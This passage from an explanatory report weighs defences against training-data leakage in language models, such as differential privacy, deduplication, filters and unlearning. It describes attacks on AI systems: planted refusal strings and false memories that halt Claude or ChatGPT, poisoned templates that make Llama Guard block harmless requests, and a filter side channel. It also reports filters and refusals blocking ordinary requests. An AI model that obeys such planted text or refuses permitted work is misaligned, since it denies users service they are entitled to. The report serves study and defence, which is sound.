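The two problems don't always occur together. The ten-minute answer, for example, consisted only of the repeated phrase. *Retracing the Past* (2025) finds that a model is usually highly uncertain about the next token for a sustained stretch just before it emits memorised text, and that simple repetition lacks this pattern. The researchers do not think such uncertainty guarantees a leak. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the drift to a few neurons in a model's early layers. Activating them took 450 repetitions in one 7-billion-weight Llama model and 4,000 in a later 8-billion-weight one.

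A cap on answer length limits wasted computation more than it limits leaks of memorised text. When asked to repeat a word, ChatGPT often drifted from the task after fewer than 200 repetitions, so a cap of 4,000 tokens would stop a ten-minute answer but leave plenty of room for memorised text.

### What users lose when a provider responds

After Nasr and colleagues published their attack, OpenAI made requests for endless repetition a breach of its rules, 404 Media reported. Few people need that function, but the restrictions that OpenAI and Google placed on log-probabilities and logit bias after the attack by Carlini and colleagues matter more to developers. Restricting log-probabilities also hampers outsiders with good reasons to attack. For example, an author who suspects that a developer trained a model on her novel needs log-probabilities for most membership tests.

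Request limits burden honest customers and may not stop a determined attacker. Suppose a provider allowed each account 100 requests a day. A programmer who needed 500 requests in an afternoon would have to stop, but the Harry Potter run would still finish in five days, and 24,000 accounts could still send 16 million requests in a week. Anthropic responded to the copying campaigns partly by tightening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, so genuine students and researchers now face more scrutiny.

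Some responses make a service slower or worse. Giving each customer a separate cache delays the first token, and training with differential privacy can make a model less accurate. Other responses remove a service altogether. OpenRouter dropped three providers after the thefts that Dragos uncovered, and their customers had to go elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also disappeared from Anthropic's chat application, but nobody has shown that the book extraction caused this.

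### Filters that block harmless requests

Providers also filter output to stop models from reciting protected text. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's page about this filter. A teacher who asked for a long quotation from the same novel might get the same reply, but the researchers did not measure how often that happens.

The nearest available figure is for a different kind of filter. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safety filters on that model, since superseded, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Despite the headline, this figure includes justified refusals. Anthropic acknowledged that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests but did not say how often.

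A crude filter can shut out particular people. In 2024, ChatGPT ended any conversation that involved one of several names, including "David Mayer" (Ars Technica, *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, 2024). A teacher could not have used it to sort a class list that included one of those names. The first name on the list probably belonged to an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted criminal, so the filter seems to have been a response to false statements rather than leaks. OpenAI called the "David Mayer" block a mistake and lifted it.

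Attackers can trigger filters on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, stopped a ChatGPT session by hiding the name in faint print inside an image. Anthropic had published a string that made Claude refuse, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone who planted the string in a file or a retrieval store could halt an application that read it. If the application kept the string in the conversation history, every later request in that conversation would fail too. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

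By then people had used the string. *Blocking Claude*, a post by a website owner, describes placing the string on web pages so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read them. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post, describes a scheduled Claude task that kept stopping without an error message. The blogger first suspected one of the task's goals and removed it, but that didn't help. The search for the cause went on for another twelve hours.

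Similar attacks can outlast a single conversation. Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* demonstrates a web page that plants a false memory in a user's ChatGPT account. ChatGPT then refuses requests in every new chat until the user finds and deletes the memory.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that makes a safety filter reject whatever accompanies it. About 30 characters, inserted into the template that an application wraps around each user's prompt, made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of harmless requests. In a second experiment, fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 poisoned examples made it refuse 78% of harmless requests. The attacker needs write access to the template or the fine-tuning data, and someone with that access could often disrupt the application in simpler but more noticeable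 ways. Both experiments targeted safety filters, so they do not show whether an attacker could trigger a copyright filter as easily.

A filter against memorised text can also leak the data it protects. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has such a filter, which blocks output that matches its training data. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows that an attacker can guess a secret, get the model to write it out, and see whether the filter blocks it. A blocked guess is probably right, while one that appears was not in the filtered data. The researchers used this method to extract private login keys from a model's training set. Removing the filter would close this channel and prevent harmless requests from being blocked by it, but the model could then output the memorised text directly.

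### Demonstrated and inferred outages

None of these sources documents an inference, reconstruction or exhaustion attack that took a public service down for its other users. Liu and colleagues kept their tests small to avoid disrupting anyone, and the ten-minute time-outs delayed only Dropbox's own requests. The evidence that hostile prompts can crowd out other users' requests comes from the simulation, but commercial servers usually process many requests at once.

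The documented losses of availability are smaller and come mostly from filters and from providers' responses. Few followed an inference or reconstruction attack. The clearest examples that did are the restrictions on log-probabilities and logit bias and the ban on endless repetition. The thefts that led to OpenRouter's removals were ordinary intrusions, and the stopped Claude task involved no leak.

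The risk of an outage is probably greatest for small private systems. In the simulation, a harmless question occupied the server for roughly five to seven seconds and a hostile one for about 80. If hospital staff asked an assistant on such a server 180 questions an hour, about 30 hostile questions an hour would use up the remaining time. One temporary worker's account could send that many. A request limit might not catch this, because a busy doctor could plausibly send 30 an hour. A token limit would catch it, since the hostile questions could use nearly a million tokens an hour. However, it could also cut off a doctor working through a difficult case.

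## Which defences limit the leakage of training data, and at what cost?

A token limit slows an attacker, but the memorised text stays in the model's weights. Developers can reduce how much a model memorises by cleaning its training data or changing how it trains. After training, they can only try to stop the model from revealing the text or to remove the text's influence, and both are harder to do reliably.

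### Removing personal data and duplicates

The most direct defence is to delete personal details before training. A model cannot memorise a card number that was never in its data, and software finds card numbers easily because they have a fixed format. Other details are harder to handle. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes direct identifiers, such as passport numbers, from details like a date or place of birth, which may identify someone only in combination. If a hospital removed a patient's name from a letter but left in that the patient was the only vet on a small island, the neighbours would still know who it was. Deleting more would protect the patient better, but the model would learn less from the letter.

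Redacting the copies a hospital shares does not help if it trains the model on the originals. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations that contained invented personal details. Their simulated attackers knew each person's name and, in some tests, a summary of the conversation or the whole conversation with the details removed. To infer a birth date, the attacker put this information in a prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each possible date with the probability it assigned to the same date after a generic phrase about dates of birth. This comparison discounted dates that the model rated as likely for anyone. Even limited context substantially improved the attack.

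Deduplication deletes repeated passages from the training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) compared two models with 1.5 billion weights, one trained on a large web collection and the other on a copy without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each model, the first produced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Repetition has such a large effect because a passage's frequency in the output rises faster than its frequency in the training data. In a separate analysis, a passage that occurred ten times in the data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

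Deduplication has few drawbacks. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that models trained on deduplicated data needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Deduplication protects less against membership inference than against the reproduction of training text. In the comparison by Kandpal and colleagues, it reduced the AUC of a test based on file compression from 0.76 to 0.67, but the AUC of a test using a reference model fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. The comparison is imperfect because the models trained with and without deduplication reproduced different passages, and the few still reproduced after deduplication may have been unusually easy to recognise.

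Near-copies also survive deduplication. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that deduplication reduced memorisation of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but not of passages repeated more often, possibly because it missed some near-duplicates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted made-up passages of 100 tokens in a set of books, ten times each, and fine-tuned a model on the books. A membership test had an AUC of 0.90 when the copies were identical and 0.87 when nine of the ten each had four tokens replaced. With 32 tokens replaced in each of the nine, the AUC was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a passage planted once.

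Replacing four evenly spaced tokens in a repeated sequence was typically enough to escape a filter that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens. Almost 30% of the repeated sequences in The Pile, a widely used training collection, had at least one near-copy of this kind. In the journal version of the study, Shilov and de Montjoye found that memorisation depends mostly on shared wording, not shared meaning. A developer could catch near-copies with looser matching, but hospital letters share so much standard wording that this might delete letters that differ only in the patient's details.

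Deduplication also does not replace a separate step to remove secrets. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* notes that it does not remove bank passwords or medical records. A letter that occurs only once stays in the training data.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training involves chance, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training process M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

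P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) forces the two sets of outcomes closer together. The term δ (delta) permits a small exception, and developers usually set it to about one in 100,000 or less.

The standard method is DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training with extra steps:

1. The software draws a random batch of records, giving each record the same small chance of selection.
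2. It computes a separate gradient for each record. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a limit C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It calculates how much privacy the run has used so far. The developer chooses the amount of noise and the number of steps so that the total stays within the chosen ε.

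Clipping limits how much one record can contribute to the gradient, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. The amount of noise does not depend on batch size, so it affects the average gradient less when the batch is larger.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. An attacker's test flags a letter as training data for some possible models and not for others. Let S be the set of models for which the test flags the letter. If the letter was in the data, the probability of getting a model in S is the true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

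TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39, so an attack can identify at most about 7.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, and at most about 0.74% at an FPR of 0.1%. These limits hold for every possible attack, even if the attacker has the weights and knows all the other records.

The limit is an upper bound on an attacker's success. Even without differential privacy, Banaei and colleagues caught only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%, because the model had processed each document once. The limit matters most for fine-tuning on a small dataset, since Ilić and colleagues identified 99.0% of members in a fully fine-tuned Llama-2. The protection weakens quickly as ε rises. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula sets no useful limit at an FPR of 1%, although actual attacks may still do much worse than the formula allows.

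Differential privacy in training protects only the training data. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) fine-tuned a small model with differential privacy at ε values of 2, 4 and 8 and matched the model's internal states to 1,500 new prompts, and the top match was correct every time. Users' prompts need other protection, such as padded messages and separate caches, and retrieval stores need permission checks.

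### What VaultGemma gave up

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights that was then the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the 13-trillion-token collection it had used for Gemma 2. Each of the 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, to keep the effect of the noise small. The hospital's 50,000 letters are less than a tenth of one batch, so the hospital would lose much more accuracy for the same privacy.

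The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a similar model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, released in 2019. Random guessing would score about 25% on the first two tests.

| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion weights) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
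| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers tested for memorisation by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages. They counted a continuation as approximately memorised if it differed from the original by no more than 10%. They detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. The result is consistent with differential privacy's mathematical guarantee, which also covers attacks the researchers did not try.

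The loss of accuracy from differential privacy includes more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the corresponding Wikipedia article supported. On recent science topics, the share was 39.5% for VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, and 50.4% for Gemma 3, which was not. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was trained before the articles existed.

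Fine-tuning with differential privacy had a similar effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics that were mostly new to the model, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% at ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9% without any fine-tuning. The difference between 31.6% and 32.9% could be chance, but the private model seems to have learned few of the new facts. Human raters sometimes disagreed with the automated scoring about individual claims, but they also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

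Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts to test how often a fact must occur before a private model learns it. Without noise, the model learned facts that occurred once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 13 or below, it did not learn even those that occurred 60 times per pass. These thresholds come from a small experiment and would be lower with much larger batches, since VaultGemma learned some trivia at ε = 2. Still, a hospital could not expect a privately trained model to learn a rare drug interaction from two or three letters, because private training limits what the model can learn from so few letters, whether about a patient or a drug.

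Google does not appear to have released a larger successor to VaultGemma. Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page describes only the 1-billion-weight model, and the follow-up paper, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), concerns fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning takes less compute than private pretraining but, as the VaultGemma researchers point out, it does not protect text that the model memorised in pretraining.

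### One person, many sequences

A differential privacy guarantee covers the addition or removal of one unit of training data, and the developer chooses the unit. For VaultGemma, the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. Some documents could appear in the data up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

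According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. A patient whose diagnosis appears in twenty letters is therefore much less protected than one whose diagnosis appears in a single letter.

The protection weakens quickly when a patient has more than one sequence. For two sequences, applying the inequality twice allows a TPR of up to e² × e² = e⁴ ≈ 55 times the FPR, or 54.6% at an FPR of 1%. For three, the factor is about 403, so the formula sets no useful limit at that FPR. These are worst-case limits, and a real attack might achieve far less.

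The remedy is to make the person the unit of protection, so that the guarantee covers removing everything one patient contributed. The software then has to clip each person's combined contribution, which usually means more noise or a less accurate model. The developer also needs to know whose data each record contains. An email, for example, can contain private facts about its sender, its recipient and anyone it mentions. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) protected whole users when fine-tuning on Enron emails, but left out received emails, forwarded messages and duplicated threads because these need more complex treatment. On a separate collection of mathematical text, it reduced the loss of accuracy by choosing a better mixture of public data for pretraining.

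Kandpal and colleagues recommend deduplicating training data even with differential privacy, because several copies of one record can together have a large effect. But *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) showed that deduplicating first can invalidate the privacy guarantee. When deduplication deletes records that resemble each other, adding one person's record can change which other records remain in the data. The guarantee covers only the first change, so the developer would have to include deduplication in the privacy calculation.

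### Refusals and output filters

Refusal training teaches a finished model to decline requests for private details or protected text. It can stop casual users, but in the *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* experiments, fine-tuning on other books was enough to make models reproduce long memorised passages.

In the OLMo experiment, training the model as an assistant also left most of the evidence of membership in place. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune the refusals away. This defence therefore gives no guarantee, though it costs the developer little. It may make the model refuse harmless requests.

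An output filter checks each answer before the user receives it and blocks text that matches a list or an index of training data. Unlike a refusal, it does not depend on the model's behaviour. It can reliably stop a long exact copy if the index is complete and the user cannot run the model without the filter. A filter that looks for 50 matching tokens would miss a paraphrase, a copy with one token changed in every 49, or a phone number, which is too short. A study by Daphne Ippolito and others, cited by Shilov and colleagues, found that models often produce near-copies of training text, so an exact-match filter would miss some leaks even when nobody was trying to evade it.

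A filter that blocks output matching the training data can itself reveal what that data contains, because a blocked guess is probably in the filter's index. Debenedetti and others demonstrated this with private login keys. The attack works even if the model has not memorised the key, so the filter can expose a record that the model alone would not have leaked. A provider could make the attack harder by limiting repeated guesses or by also blocking common text from outside the training data, but the second measure would block more harmless answers. Attackers can also trigger a filter deliberately to deny service.

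### Removing a record after training

Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as though certain records had never been in its training data. One reason to develop it, given in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), is that the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. The surest method is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch. This can be extremely expensive for a large model, and it can fail if near-copies of the records remain in the data, as in the retraining experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues.

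Deleting one person's data can also expose someone else's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tested this on fine-tuned models by deleting the personal details that an attack had extracted and repeating the fine-tuning. The attack then recovered details it had not recovered before. Deleting randomly chosen email addresses could have the same effect. If one patient asked the hospital to erase his letters, the retrained model might start to reveal another patient's details, so the hospital would have to test the model again after every deletion.

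Later training can also make older training data easier to extract. In the same study, fine-tuning on additional personal details increased the extraction of details already in the training set, in one case more than sevenfold. A hospital that updated its assistant every month could therefore invalidate an earlier privacy test without adding any data about the patients affected.

Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to make the unwanted text less probable, but it is hard to prove that the information has gone. A model may stop reproducing a letter and still answer questions about it, and as Cooper and colleagues stress, a text that a memorisation test does not detect may still be in the weights. If the weights are public, someone with both the old and new versions can look for passages whose probability has fallen sharply, which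 may point to the deleted records.

Developers commonly check unlearning with membership inference, but Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, find pitfalls in the existing measures. Ribero's alternative tests statistically whether two sets of observations come from different distributions, but according to Nachez, in *Machine unlearning*, researchers have not yet validated it on large language models. Sarmasarkar (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, describes a test that can disprove a claim of unlearning, and tried it on images and Shakespeare's text. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a better test might still find a trace of the data.

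### Auditing with planted canaries

Differential privacy depends on correct software, and a programming error could leave out some of the noise. An auditor can look for such errors by planting canaries in the training data, which here are made-up records rather than the fake login keys that Dragos planted in prompts. The auditor writes 1,000 random records, flips a coin to decide whether to include each one, and lets the developer train the model. The auditor then uses a membership attack to guess which records were included, and may skip doubtful cases. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, note that early audits often required retraining the model, while newer ones need only one training run.

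If the guarantee is ε = 2 and δ is negligible, the attack can be right about a canary at most

e² / (1 + e²) ≈ 88%

of the time. The coin makes inclusion and exclusion equally likely beforehand, and the guarantee allows the model to shift those odds by a factor of at most e². Suppose the auditor guesses 100 canaries and gets 97 right. The probability of doing so well would be no more than about 0.16% if the guarantee held, so it is almost certainly false.

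If the auditor got 80 right, ε would probably be at least 0.9, but it could be 2 or 20, because a stronger attack or different canaries might have revealed more. An audit can therefore refute a claimed guarantee and measure a minimum leak, but it cannot certify that a model is private. It also tests only the unit that the auditor planted, so an audit with single records would not detect a leak about a patient whose details are spread over twenty letters.

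Auditors of a model that is already in use cannot plant canaries in its training data, so they have to compare known members of that data with known non-members. Any other difference between the two groups can look like a leak. Yang and colleagues developed a correction that estimates how the non-members would have scored if they had come from the same kind of source as the members, but it relies on assumptions that the auditor cannot fully check. A developer who plants canaries before training avoids this problem but adds a little meaningless text to the data.

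The table sets out what each measure can deliver.

| Measure | Attack it limits | Kind of guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data | Extraction of the details removed | Certain for details fully removed; none for those missed | Less useful data |
| Deduplication | Extraction, mainly of repeated text | None; measured reduction of about 10 to 20 times | Small; near-copies remain |
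| Differentially private training | Membership inference and extraction | Mathematical, for the chosen unit and ε | Accuracy, computing power, more false statements |
| Refusal training | Casual extraction | None; fine-tuning can undo it | Some refusals of harmless requests |
| Output filter | Long exact copies in answers | Reliable for exact matches in its index | Blocked harmless answers; can reveal membership |
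| Unlearning by retraining | Extraction of the deleted records | Strong if no copies remain; other people's data may surface | A new training run for each deletion |
| Unlearning by adjusting weights | Extraction of the deleted records | Usually none; tests can only refute it | Possible loss of accuracy; hard to verify |
| Canary audit | None directly; it detects leaks | Statistical evidence of a minimum leak | Planted text and expert time |
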